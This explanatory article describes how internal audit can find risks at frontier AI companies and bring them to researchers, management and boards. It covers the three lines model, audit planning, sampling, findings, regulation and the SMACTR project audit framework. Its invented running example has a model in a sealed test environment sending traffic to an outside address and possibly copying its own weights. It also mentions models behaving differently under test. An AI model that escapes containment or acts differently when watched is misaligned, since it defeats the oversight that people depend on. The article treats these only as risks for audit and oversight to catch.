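# Internal audit in AI companies: how risks are found and brought to researchers and management

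## What internal audit means in a company that builds AI

In an internal audit, an organisation's own people compare its work with a set standard and report what they find to someone with the authority to act. Banks, listed companies and public bodies keep permanent teams for this, and *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates the discipline to the 1930s. Companies that build advanced AI adopted it late. The term also has a broader meaning in AI than in banking. Some people use it for a review of how a whole company manages risk, and others for a technical examination of a single trained model.

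Suppose an engineer is watching a test run in which a new model solves programming tasks inside a sealed environment, and the logs show the model sending requests to an outside address. The cause may be a configuration error, or the model may be able to get around its restrictions. The decision to stop the run belongs to a vice president three levels up, so the engineer tells the team lead. The team lead mentions some odd network traffic to the research director, who sends the vice president a weekly summary that marks the run as on schedule. Nobody has lied, but the vice president does not know there is a decision to make.

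Passing a problem to someone with more authority is called escalation, and here it failed even though no one broke a rule. Internal audit gives the information another way to reach people with authority. Someone outside the reporting chain reads the logs, compares them with the company's rules, and reports to a person the research director does not control.

### What makes a check an audit

An audit has four elements: a standard to check against, evidence, some independence, and a report to someone who can act. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) illustrates this with finance, where an accounting firm checks a company's financial statement against a recognised accounting standard. Auditors can check an AI system or a company's governance in the same way.

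The standard has to exist before the check begins. In the engineer's company, it might be a rule that test environments must block all outside connections and that staff must suspend any run in which one gets through. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which writes the professional standards for internal auditors, calls what an auditor checks against the "criteria." The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines a finding as a gap between the criteria and the actual condition of what the auditor is reviewing. Without a rule on outside connections, the auditor could report only that the traffic looked strange, and the research director could disagree.

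The evidence here would be the logs, the configuration files and interviews with the people on shift. The auditor has a finding if the evidence shows a gap, and can give assurance if it shows that the block on connections worked. Assurance is an evidence-backed statement that a control works, and a control is any rule, procedure or technical measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm.

Independence comes in degrees, and it differs from objectivity. The IIA defines objectivity as an individual auditor's unbiased state of mind, and independence as the absence of conditions that could bias the audit function's work. The engineer who built the sealed environment may judge it honestly and still lack independence, because a bad result would count against their own work.

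Definitions of audit often leave out the person who receives the report. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites an engineering standard that describes an audit as "an independent evaluation of conformance" to regulations, plans and procedures, but the standard's description doesn't include a recipient. The paper adds that audit results can be ambiguous, so auditors need to identify the decision makers who can respond to them. In the engineer's case, identifying the decision maker matters more than anything else in the definition, because the information already existed but had stopped one level below the person who could act on it.

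Several other safety activities resemble audit and often feed it:

- An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do, for example how many hacking tasks it completes. The score becomes audit evidence once someone compares it with a limit that the company set in advance.
- Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. A successful attack proves a weakness. A failed one says little about whether the company followed its own rules.
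- Monitoring is the continuous observation of systems in use, normally by people who run or oversee them. An auditor would test whether the monitoring works, for instance by checking whether the stray requests set off an alert.
- External audit can have all four elements, but the auditor comes from outside the organisation.

The boundary between internal and external audit depends on the definition. Under the more common one, an auditor is internal if he or she is part of the organisation under review. Schuett mentions another, based on whether the auditor and the company have a contract. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, does not regard itself as an auditor. Schuett counts it as an external one because OpenAI and Anthropic have commissioned it to evaluate their models, but under the contract-based definition it would be internal.

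### The three lines

Many large companies divide responsibility for risk according to the Three Lines Model. The IIA (2020) issued the model as a revision of the older Three Lines of Defense and updated it in 2024. Schuett reports that most listed companies use it and that it is especially popular in finance, though it has critics.

In an AI company, the first line consists of the research and engineering teams that design, train and ship models. They create the risk and are responsible for managing it. Safety, security and compliance teams make up the second line. They provide expertise, set requirements, and monitor and challenge the builders' work. Internal audit is the third line. It is independent of the managers it examines, tests whether the work of both the builders and the safety teams is sound, and reports to the board.

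In the engineer's company, the research team configured the test environment and a security team wrote the rule about outside connections. An internal auditor would check whether the configuration matched the rule, whether the security team's alerts went off, and whether anyone with the authority to stop the run heard about it.

The IIA says that the lines are roles and need not match the organisation chart, so one team or person can hold both first-line and second-line roles. This matters in AI companies, where the same safety researcher may train a model to refuse dangerous requests (first-line work) and test whether it reliably refuses them (second-line work). Schuett points out that the people who develop a model often also run its evaluations during training, and that they may play down a worrying result, consciously or not, because they want to ship quickly.

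A separate safety team reduces this problem but does not remove it. The IIA holds that second-line staff are never fully independent of management, even when their leader reports directly to the board, because they take part in management's decisions. Internal auditors protect their independence by staying out of such decisions and not giving assurance on anything they run or have recently run. If the head of audit is also in charge of compliance with the company's safety rules, someone else has to audit that compliance.

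### Executives, the board and its committees

The executive team, led by the chief executive officer, runs the company, and the research, engineering and safety teams answer to it. The board of directors oversees the executives, can replace them, and decides how much risk the company is willing to take. Boards often delegate some oversight to small committees of directors, such as a risk and safety committee or an audit committee, which typically receives the internal auditors' reports. A safety committee can also be a group of staff below the board who review safety evidence and advise or decide on training, internal use or release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, announced in 2023, is one example.

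Non-executive directors work part-time, and Schuett argues that this leaves them dependent on what the executives choose to tell them. Internal audit exists largely to remove that dependence. A chief risk officer, where a company has one, tells the board how large the risks are. The chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, tells the board how far it can trust that assessment, for example by reporting that the method behind it is flawed.

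Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, shows how these roles can overlap. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, says that chief executive Dario Amodei sits on the board and president Daniela Amodei chairs it. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Two people with those backgrounds could hardly find the engineer's log entry themselves, so they need someone to bring it to them.

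A board's formal authority over executives does not always hold when the board uses it. OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls the episode when considering who at Anthropic could say no if commercial pressure conflicted with the company's mission. Schuett thinks it is difficult to tell what, if anything, internal audit would have changed at OpenAI. Better information would have addressed the directors' complaint about candour, but probably not the pressure that followed the dismissal.

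Many frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models, have committed to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. As Gomez and colleagues explain, signatories must assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets them choose who does the assessing.

### Three activities under one name

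Schuett warns that "internal audit" can mean either the independent function that reports to the board (the strict sense) or any audit that insiders carry out (the loose sense). In AI companies, the loose sense covers two activities worth distinguishing, one concerning a system still under development and the other a model that already exists.

| Activity | What it examines | Who does it | When | For whom |
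|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work of the internal audit function | Whether risk management and controls work across the company | A team independent of the managers it examines | Repeatedly, on a plan that the board approves | The board, and management |
| Project audit | One AI system and the choices behind it | Colleagues outside the project team | During development, before launch | The project team and the managers who decide on launch |
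| Model audit | One trained model: dangerous capabilities, hidden faults, unwanted behaviour | Company staff with the technical skill | Usually after training, before internal use or release | Those who decide on use or release |

The three kinds of audit would produce very different reports on the stray network requests. Colleagues doing a project audit might have noticed months earlier that the test plan gave nobody on shift the authority to stop a run. Staff doing a model audit would try to find out whether the model regularly sends requests out of sealed environments, and what triggers them. The internal audit function would examine whether the rule on outside connections works in all the company's test runs, and why the engineer's report got no further than the research director.

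Project audits and model audits vary in how well they meet the definition of an audit. Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google when they wrote, proposed checking projects against the company's own published AI principles, which provide a standard, though often a vague one. A model audit may start with no standard beyond looking for anything alarming, which makes it closer to research. It can still be worth doing, but executives have more room to argue about what a result means.

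When Schuett argued for internal audit functions in the strict sense at frontier developers, he found no developer that seemed to have one, based on public information. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance over these companies' governance as a whole, rather than over particular models and security measures.

### Where the risk sits

Gomez and colleagues sort the risks an auditor might examine into three levels. Model-level risk lies in the model's behaviour, as when it refuses a dangerous chemistry question in one wording but answers it in another. System-level risk lies in the technology and procedures around the model. For example, loose access rights could let an employee copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and take them away. Governance-level risk lies in how people make decisions, as when a manager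 approves a release without the safety sign-off that the company's rules require.

Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the others. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. The company had risk registers and incident policies, but its staff left known software vulnerabilities unpatched, and attackers used them. An auditor who read only the policies would have been reassured. Conversely, a model can pass every test and still do harm because somebody stole it.

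Insiders are well placed to examine all three levels. Raji and colleagues note that outside auditors often see only a model's outputs, because companies tend to protect training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets, and that outsiders tend to arrive after release, when users may already have been harmed. Employees can examine a system while its design can still change, and can ask the people who designed it why they made their choices. Their findings can lead the company to redesign the system or abandon it. They can also examine internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff or systems, which Gomez and colleagues describe as largely beyond the reach of current outside assurance. However, internal auditors depend on the company they are examining for their pay, their careers and the access itself.

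## How an independent internal audit function works

An internal audit function works in a cycle, usually a year long. The auditors list what they could examine, rank it by risk, and ask the board to approve a plan. They then carry out the audits, report what they find, record how management responds, and later check whether the problems have been fixed.

The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) contains the profession's rules, organized into 15 principles with detailed standards under each. Every standard has requirements, which use "must", and common practices, which use "should" or "may". The rules apply to both a company's own auditors and contractors. A function that cannot meet a requirement, for example because it has only one employee, may achieve the same aim in another way, but its head has to document and explain the deviation.

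### From a list of risks to an approved plan

Gomez and colleagues illustrate the audit cycle with invented examples for an AI developer. The auditors begin by learning the company's objectives, strategy and risk appetite (the amount of risk the board is willing to take). They read strategic plans, board papers and the frontier safety framework, which contains the company's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models.

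Next they draw up a risk register, which scores each risk by likelihood and impact. Three risks in the illustration share the top score of 15: a catastrophic cyberattack by outsiders using the model, theft of the weights by a state, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A capability test that misses something dangerous scores 10, and misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8. Three of the five entries, including the one on weapons, have no date for the last assessment, so their scores are guesses until someone assesses those risks.

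Auditors should focus on the areas with the highest residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the company's controls take effect. A severe risk with several well-tested controls may need less attention than a moderate risk with one untested control.

The auditors then trace how each harm could come about, step by step, and mark every point where a control ought to interrupt it. This gives them the audit universe, an inventory of everything in the company that they could audit. For the cyberattack, Gomez and colleagues arrive at five items:

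- the evaluation that should detect hacking ability before release
- the classifier, a program that screens the model's outputs and should block harmful ones
- the monitoring that should notice misuse after release
- the company's ability to contain an incident and repair the damage
- the procedure for deciding whether to release the model

One item can guard against several risks. For example, almost any serious failure calls for incident response, so an audit of incident response covers more than cyberattacks.

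The chief audit executive turns the inventory into a plan. In the illustration, the auditors spend 100 days in the first quarter on the cyber evaluation, because the risk is high and rising, 100 days in the second on the classifier, and 80 days in the third on incident response, which nobody has tested. The board or one of its committees approves the plan. This protects the auditors, because a research director who wants a project removed from the plan has to persuade the board members.

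During an audit, auditors judge each control on its design and its operation. A rule that tells staff to report alerts to a manager who left last year fails on design even if staff follow it, while a sound rule that staff ignore fails on operation.

Gomez and colleagues suggest several ways to test whether a company's safety framework operates in practice. Auditors can look for documented cases in which the framework stopped or changed a release, and for releases that went ahead despite unresolved safety concerns. They can also check cryptographically that the model customers use is the one the safety team evaluated.

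### Testing one rule with a sample

Suppose the company whose vice president never heard about the stray network requests has since adopted a new rule. The person on shift must pass every high-severity monitoring alert within one hour to a manager with the authority to stop the run, and must record the time and the manager's decision. The monitoring system logged 400 such alerts last quarter. Checking one alert means reading the record, finding the messages around it and perhaps talking to the people involved, so the auditors draw a random sample.

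If a share p of the alerts broke the rule, a randomly chosen alert is clean with probability 1 − p. A random sample of n alerts contains no breaches with probability (1 − p)^n.

| Share of alerts that broke the rule | Chance that a sample of 20 shows no breach | Chance that a sample of 59 shows no breach | Sample size that cuts the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | 59 |
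| 1% | 82% | 55% | 299 |

The last column comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for n, which gives roughly 3/p when p is small. The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the whole. If auditors draw 59 alerts from only 400, and 20 of the 400 broke the rule, the chance of missing all 20 is about 4% instead of 5%.

If 5% or more of the 400 alerts had broken the rule, the auditors would very probably have found at least one breach in their sample of 59. Finding none doesn't prove that there were none, because the sample would more likely than not miss all the breaches if there were only four. One of those four might be the only alert that mattered, since the calculation treats a harmless misconfiguration the same as a model copying its own weights. A sensible auditor would therefore check every alert in the most serious class and sample only the rest.

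The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise every breach they examine. They may miss one if someone filled in the record afterwards, or wrote "escalated" after telling a colleague with no authority. If the auditors recognise only half of the breaches, their chance of finding none in 59 alerts at a 5% breach rate rises from 5% to 22%.

Auditors cannot find alerts that never went off by sampling the log. If a model sends traffic through a channel nobody monitors, the log has no entry for it. The auditors can cover part of this gap by sending a harmless request out of the sealed environment and checking whether an alert goes off and whom it reaches. They also need the complete log and have to draw the sample themselves, because a team that picks its own records can pick good ones. The sample covers only last quarter, so if the company replaces its monitoring software next month,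 the auditors can infer little about the new system from it.

### The finding and its four parts

Suppose the 59 alerts include four breaches. That is 7% of the sample, and the usual 95% confidence interval puts the rate for the whole quarter somewhere between 2% and 16%. The auditors now have a finding to write, and by convention it has four parts:

- The criterion is what should happen, according to a rule that existed before the audit.
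- The condition is what the auditors observed.
- The cause is why the two differ.
- The effect is the harm that has followed or could follow.

The IIA has auditors choose the criteria while planning an audit. The cause is usually the hardest part of a finding to write. "Staff did not follow the procedure" only repeats the condition, and management is likely to respond with just a reminder email.

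The finding in the invented company might read as follows.

| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The monitoring policy requires the person on shift to pass every high-severity alert to a manager who can stop the run, within one hour, and to record the time and the decision. |
| Condition | The audit team drew 59 of the quarter's 400 high-severity alerts at random. In four cases no authorised manager heard of the alert within the hour. In three of these the person on shift told the team lead, who cannot stop a run. In the other, nobody passed the alert on until the next morning. |
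| Cause | The alerting software notifies only the research team's own channel. The rota names no authorised manager for nights and weekends, when all four breaches happened. |
| Effect | The four runs continued for between 3 and 31 hours after the alert. In the longest, the model kept sending requests to an outside address throughout. A model with harmful capabilities could act on outside systems for just as long before anyone decided whether to stop it. |
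| Rating | High |
| Recommendations | (a) Name an authorised manager for every shift and send alerts to that person directly. (b) Suspend a run automatically if no manager responds within one hour. |
| Management's response | The head of research agrees to (a). She declines (b), because false alarms would interrupt long training runs, and accepts the remaining risk. |
| Owner and date | Head of research operations, 31 March |
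| Follow-up | In July the audit team will sample the alerts from April to June and trigger test alerts on two nights. |

A rating of "high" needs to be defined before anyone disputes it. In a guide to reporting results, the IIA (2025) tells auditors to rate the significance of findings using well-defined criteria. Without them, the head of research could accept every fact in the table and still argue for lowering the rating to "medium".

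In the sample finding that Gomez and colleagues give, an imaginary company deletes the conversations around an incident on its normal schedule, before investigators can read them. The auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, for example 90 days. They rate the finding only "medium", but missing records also limit every later audit of incidents, because the auditors would have nothing to sample.

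### When management accepts the risk

The head of research made a risk acceptance by declining the automatic stop. A risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named manager to proceed with a known risk without reducing it further. Managers have to make such decisions, and many are reasonable. The auditors want to know whether the risk accepted here is greater than the board agreed to tolerate.

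The IIA has a separate rule for this case, Standard 11.5, on communicating the acceptance of risks. Grant Thornton, an accounting and consulting firm, says in its summary of part of the standard that chief audit executives should agree with the board on how to document and communicate any acceptance of risk beyond the company's risk appetite. In practice, the chief audit executive first takes the disagreement to senior management, then to the board if that fails to settle it. Her job is to make sure the directors know that a decision exists, which the vice president in the original story did not know. She doesn't overrule the head of research or choose the remedy.

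The rule works best when the board has written its limits down. A risk appetite statement, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, sets measurable limits, such as zero tolerance for a model that assists with weapons of mass destruction. If the board has said that no run may continue for more than two hours with an unexplained outside connection, 31 hours is too long. Without such a limit, the head of research can call 31 hours acceptable, and the chief audit executive can rely only on her own judgement to disagree.

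The audit cycle ends with a check of the repair, which the IIA covers in Standard 15.2. A new rota doesn't show that the problem is fixed, so the auditors draw another 59 alerts from the months after the change. If all of them are clean, the repair probably worked. If the breach rate were still 7%, a sample of this size would be clean less than 2% of the time. However, the original rate is uncertain. If it was really 2% all along, the second sample would be clean about 30% of the time without any improvement, so the planned test alerts matter.

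### Schuett's case for AI companies, and its limits

Internal audit is not specific to AI, but Schuett argues that AI companies need it more than most. Methods for assessing AI risk are newer than those in nuclear power or aviation, so some of them will be flawed. The safety bodies that existed when he wrote had narrower jobs than checking these methods for flaws. OpenAI's Preparedness team dealt only with catastrophic risks, and Google DeepMind's internal safety council focused mostly on the company's ethical principles.

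He gives most attention to model evaluations, and lists four ways in which they can mislead a company:

- The company may never test for some dangerous capability. Auditors could examine how it chooses its tests and ask other developers what they run.
- Results from the laboratory may not carry over to real use. Auditors could take a first batch of results, try to predict the next, and tell decision makers how well the predictions held up.
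- The people who built the model may read worrying results too kindly. Auditors could sit in on those discussions and challenge the interpretation.
- A model may behave differently because it is under test. Auditors with enough technical skill could try to measure this themselves, much as a team at Anthropic has a mandate to show how the company's own safety strategies could fail.

Auditors can also check how a company applies its safety framework. The 2023 and 2024 frameworks that Schuett examined committed companies to pause development or deployment if their safety measures fell short of a model's capabilities. A pause is very expensive, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the measures are good enough, or to claim to follow the framework without really following it. Auditors could attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to check whether this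 was happening. The frameworks also gave boards a role in these decisions. OpenAI's allowed the board to overrule management, and Anthropic's required board approval for changes. That made it riskier for directors to depend on executives for information. Schuett adds that auditors could receive reports from staff who fear retaliation, though he concedes that this isn't a typical role for them.

Schuett concedes three limits, the first being that audit slows work down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessments. Repeating the work could have added weeks or months. He replies that such delays can also benefit the company, and points to Google's chatbot Bard, whose mistakes in a public demonstration wiped $100 billion, or 9%, off the market value of Google's parent company. This reply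 covers only part of the problem, because investors react at once to an embarrassing public error but may not react to weak security around a model's weights until somebody steals them.

The other two limits are capture and dependence on individual auditors. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent of them, so Schuett recommends outside auditors as a complement. The benefits also depend on whether the auditors can recognise a bad practice, and he saw few people with expertise in both AI and internal audit. He suggests training some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in audit. Both groups would start without an established method for auditing frontier AI, and any method they developed could soon go out of date.

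Schuett concludes that the limits do not outweigh the benefits. Friction seems the least troubling of the three, because a company at least gets some benefit from delaying a release. A captured or unqualified audit team is worse than a slow one because it gives the board a clean report that means nothing, and the directors may then ask fewer questions than they would have without it. How often this would happen in AI companies is unknown. Schuett argues from other industries and leaves measurement until at least one AI developer has such a function to study.

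He also warns against simply adding more reports. A board that hears from compliance staff, safety teams, internal auditors and outside evaluators, each using different terms, can tire of the reports or combine them wrongly. The directors might believe the safety framework is effective without knowing that the company never implemented parts of it. Professional practice is therefore for the chief audit executive to coordinate with the other groups and point out what none of them covers.

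### Choosing what to audit

Gomez and colleagues divide the question of how to set up such a function, which Schuett left open, into four choices. On scope, they compare audits of the model, the systems around it, and the company's governance.

| Scope | What the audit can establish | What it leaves out | How fast results go stale | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests and safeguards reflect how the model really behaves | Theft of the weights, and failures of security or management | Fast, as new attacks and models appear | High: needs scarce specialists and can hold up a release |
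| Systems | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use | How often attacks on the model succeed, and whether releasing it was right | More slowly | Medium: ordinary IT and security audit skills carry over |
| Governance | Whether the right people decide, with the right information | Whether the technical controls work at all | Slowest | Low: mainly interviews and documents |

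Governance audits are cheap and stay valid for longest, which will appeal to a company short of money or patience, but Equifax might well have passed one. Combining all three types of audit costs the most, but the escalation finding shows how closely they connect. It involved a governance problem, the missing name on the rota, and a system problem, the notification settings. The auditors would have missed both if they had examined only the model.

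### Who does the work

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm to do all the auditing, or keep a small internal team that brings in specialists, an arrangement called co-sourcing.

Auditors employed by the company know how it works, can follow up on fixes over years, and do not need to take confidential information outside the company. Outsiders may see their audits as the company checking its own work. An AI company would probably recruit some auditors from its own technical teams, so it needs a cooling-off period before they audit anything they helped to build.

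An outside firm can start quickly and brings established methods and experience from other companies. But the developer has to either share its most sensitive information with the firm or restrict what the firm sees, which makes the audit less useful. The firm may also sell the developer advice or software, which gives it a reason to avoid upsetting the developer. A company can change who does its audits as it grows. The British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, moved to co-sourcing, and by 2024 did most of the work itself.

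Gomez and colleagues favour co-sourcing, in which a chief audit executive inside the company can call in outside specialists. The internal team can then keep the most sensitive material to itself and have the specialists work from written answers or checklists. They compare this with METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. In that review, METR relied largely on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions. This arrangement protects secrets, but the specialists are judging what the company tells them and have seen little of the underlying evidence. Co-sourcing also takes more coordination, and the company has to decide in advance who is responsible for a finding and who makes sure the problem is fixed.

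### How often to audit

An internal audit function needs to set how often it revises its plan and how often it examines each item on it. Revising the plan takes few resources, mainly the chief audit executive's time. The IIA requires a new assessment of the underlying risks at least once a year, and Gomez and colleagues recommend that AI companies also update the plan at set points within the year, at a minimum. As an example of how quickly a plan can become outdated, they note that in August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks carried out with its model, and by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation.

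Audits are expensive. In most industries, auditors examine high-risk areas about once a year, moderate ones every one to two years, and low-risk ones every two to three. The paper estimates that major AI models are released about 110 days apart on average, so an annual audit of a model's safeguards would miss about two out of three releases. Quarterly audits would keep up better, but they take safety staff away from the work under review, and few companies in any industry attempt them. The paper suggests reserving them for the fastest-moving risks and for the period after a serious incident.

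Between annual and quarterly audits, internal audit can also use rapid reviews and continuous auditing. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks and can examine a sudden problem outside the audit plan, such as a release without the required safety sign-off, but it gives only limited assurance. Continuous auditing uses software to test controls all the time. For the escalation rule, a program could compare the time of every alert with the time an authorised manager acknowledged it, so auditors would not need a sample. Somebody would still have to audit the program, and it would miss alerts that never went off, just as a sample would.

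### What the auditors may see

The IIA expects auditors to have unrestricted access to whatever they need. In an AI company this could be dangerous, because each additional person with access to the model's weights adds a way for them to leak. Gomez and colleagues therefore divide the information into four kinds, and the escalation audit shows what each kind adds.

The auditors could use structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, to confirm that the escalation rule exists and see who is supposed to receive alerts. Procedural information, such as manuals and system documentation, would show them the empty night shifts on the rota. They would need operational information, such as interviews and incident records, to learn that people told their team leads instead. Technical information, such as system logs and model weights, would let them check the alerts against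 the network traffic. Each type of information shows what happened more directly than the one before, but is also more sensitive.

An audit that only reviews written procedures can miss serious failures. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX airliner, but only audits of its operations revealed that staff systematically failed to follow them. Gomez and colleagues link this failure to fatal accidents. Some useful work, however, needs no access to a model. METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous purposes, and made recommendations from the documentation alone.

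When auditors need sensitive technical material, a company can control how they see it. Generalists might read governance papers on ordinary office systems, while technical specialists work in a clean room, a closed environment with no outside network and no way to copy anything out. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, access to the hidden reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models for a limited time and a limited number of queries. If a company still refuses access, the auditors should give only limited assurance and explain how the gap affects their conclusions. Directors need to read that explanation because a finding of no problems means much less if the auditors never saw the logs.

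### What the EU code and the White House accord ask for

The EU's Code of Practice is one of two documents that now call for developers to have something close to an internal audit function. Under its Commitment 8, signatories assign responsibility for severe, large-scale risks in four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. These correspond closely, in that order, to the board and the first, second and third lines. Gomez and colleagues wrote their paper to show how an internal audit function could fill the assurance role.

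Neither the EU's AI Act nor the Code requires a developer to create a department called internal audit. The Act is binding on companies that offer the most advanced models on the European market and requires them to manage the risks, but Schuett notes that it contains no rules on internal audit. The Code is a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, according to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter. A developer that signs the Code undertakes to give someone the job of assurance. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on the same site, explains that developers may also show compliance by other appropriate methods. According to the overview, the Act's rules for these models apply from 2 August 2025, and the European Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or recalling a model.

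The other document is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

1. controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways
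2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that problems get fixed
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work, receives the reports and ensures that the company repairs what they identify

The 4-point AI accord signed by Trump and industry leaders calls for an internal team that looks like an internal audit function, though its wording is looser than the profession's. The team is to "ensure all of the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord doesn't require the team to be independent of the executives who run the controls, so a compliance group that reports to the head of research could qualify.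 It also makes the team responsible for seeing that problems are fixed, whereas internal auditors normally leave repairs to management and check them afterwards.

The board committee makes up for some of this. It is to oversee the internal and external auditors and the teams that operate the controls, and it receives reports from all of them. If a company let its internal team report directly to the committee, with no executive editing the reports, it would have most of what Schuett asked for. However, no explicit term prevents a company from sending every report through the chief executive first.

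The accord has no legal force. According to the National Law Review, it creates no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It leaves open who counts as independent, what the outside auditors must test, whether anyone publishes their reports, and what the board committee must do about a serious problem. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Until then, companies that ignore their promises risk embarrassment rather than having to answer to a regulator, as they may if they neglect the risks covered by the AI Act.

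No signatory is yet publicly known to have created the internal team in response to the accord. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an early account by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes what the companies promised but does not name any that has set up the team. This is weak evidence about what exists inside the companies, because one could set up a team without announcing it or decide that an existing safety or security group already qualifies. Outsiders could tell the difference if the companies published who appoints the team's head, who approves its plan, and who reads its reports before the board does.

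## Auditing an AI project while it is being built

Internal auditors work through a company on a yearly plan, so they may reach an AI system long after its team has made the main design choices. A project audit follows one system from the first proposal to the decision to launch. The method comes from Raji and colleagues, who worked at Google and the Partnership on AI, which has Google as a partner. They borrowed from industries that already kept records of how products were designed. US law, for instance, requires medical device makers to document each stage of design, and they keep the evidence in a "design history file".

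The framework has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The initials give it the name SMACTR.

### Five stages and the documents they leave

To explain the stages, Raji and colleagues invent Company X, a large consulting firm that builds AI systems to order. It has adopted the principles of transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One client wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. Another, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

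| Stage | What the auditors receive | Documents that result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The product proposal and the company's statement of principles | Ethical review of the planned use; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Access to the people on the project and to records of earlier versions | Maps of the people involved and of the system; report on interviews; first draft of the failure analysis |
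| Artifact collection | The project's technical records, including descriptions of the model and its data | Checklist of which records exist |
| Testing | The system itself and the ranked list of possible failures | Test results; chart of ethical risks |
| Reflection | The results of the earlier stages | Final risk analysis; repair plan; design history file; summary report |

During scoping, the auditors ask what the system is for and whom it could affect, and look at what happened when others built something similar. They hardly examine the system itself. The worst they expect from the photo booth is an annoyed or excluded customer, whereas a poor screening tool could contribute to a child's death or the break-up of a family. The screening tool's developers learn that the client's request doesn't settle the hardest question, which is how much influence a model should have on such a decision.

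At this stage, the project is audited against the company's own principles. These are often vague, but Raji and colleagues would use them as a guide until firmer standards exist. They also want the ethical review to include independent experts and members of marginalised groups, since developers may not see their own assumptions. These reviewers can help identify harms that nobody inside the company has thought of. The company can still interpret "safety" generously, however, until someone writes down an error rate that would breach the principle.

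In the mapping stage, the auditors find out who has worked on the project, interview them and diagram the whole system. Decisions that are sensible on their own can cause problems together. Suppose one Company X team picks a large set of celebrity photographs for training, and another sets the camera to take a picture only when the model is very confident. Guests who smile less broadly than celebrities might then never be photographed. Raji and colleagues expect the smile detector to fail for people with autism and those from cultures where people look solemn in photographs. For the screening tool, false alarms would overwhelm staff and could separate families, while missed cases could leave a child injured or dead. The developers learn who would be harmed by each kind of error, which an average accuracy figure does not show.

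Next, the auditors collect the records. Two of the most useful are the model card, which describes what a model is for and how it performs for different groups, and the datasheet, which describes how the data was gathered. In the example, the photographs come from CelebA, a public set of celebrity faces. It looks balanced by gender, at 58.1% women, but 77.8% of the people are 45 or younger, and 85.8% fall into one of two skin-tone groups. The smile team probably had not looked up these figures, although it could have.

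Outsiders can do little of this. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examines the social network's recommendation system from a partial copy of its code and lists the dead ends. It compares these to what the mapping and collection stages would produce if auditors could not question engineers or see undisclosed settings.

A checklist of documents can turn the audit into box-ticking. Raji and colleagues recommend avoiding yes/no questions, for example by asking engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, and tying the questions to real failures. An engineer can still write a good description of a cursory assessment, so the answers are most useful when auditors compare them with the interviews.

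If a record is missing, the auditors may require the project team to write it, or they may write it themselves. They lose some independence when they write records themselves or draft the repair plan jointly with the engineers. In the three lines model, project auditors are therefore closer to the safety and compliance teams than to the internal audit function. Internal audit could usefully check whether project audits take place and whether anyone acts on them.

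Auditors do most of their hands-on work in the testing stage, when they try to provoke the failures on their list. They use faces chosen to confuse the smile detector, or invented family profiles that might expose a bias by race or income. They then chart each risk as high, medium or low based on its likelihood and severity. In the example, the smile detector performs worse for some under-represented groups, which puts the justice principle at risk. Both products also raise privacy problems, since one uses data about minors and the other uses faces.

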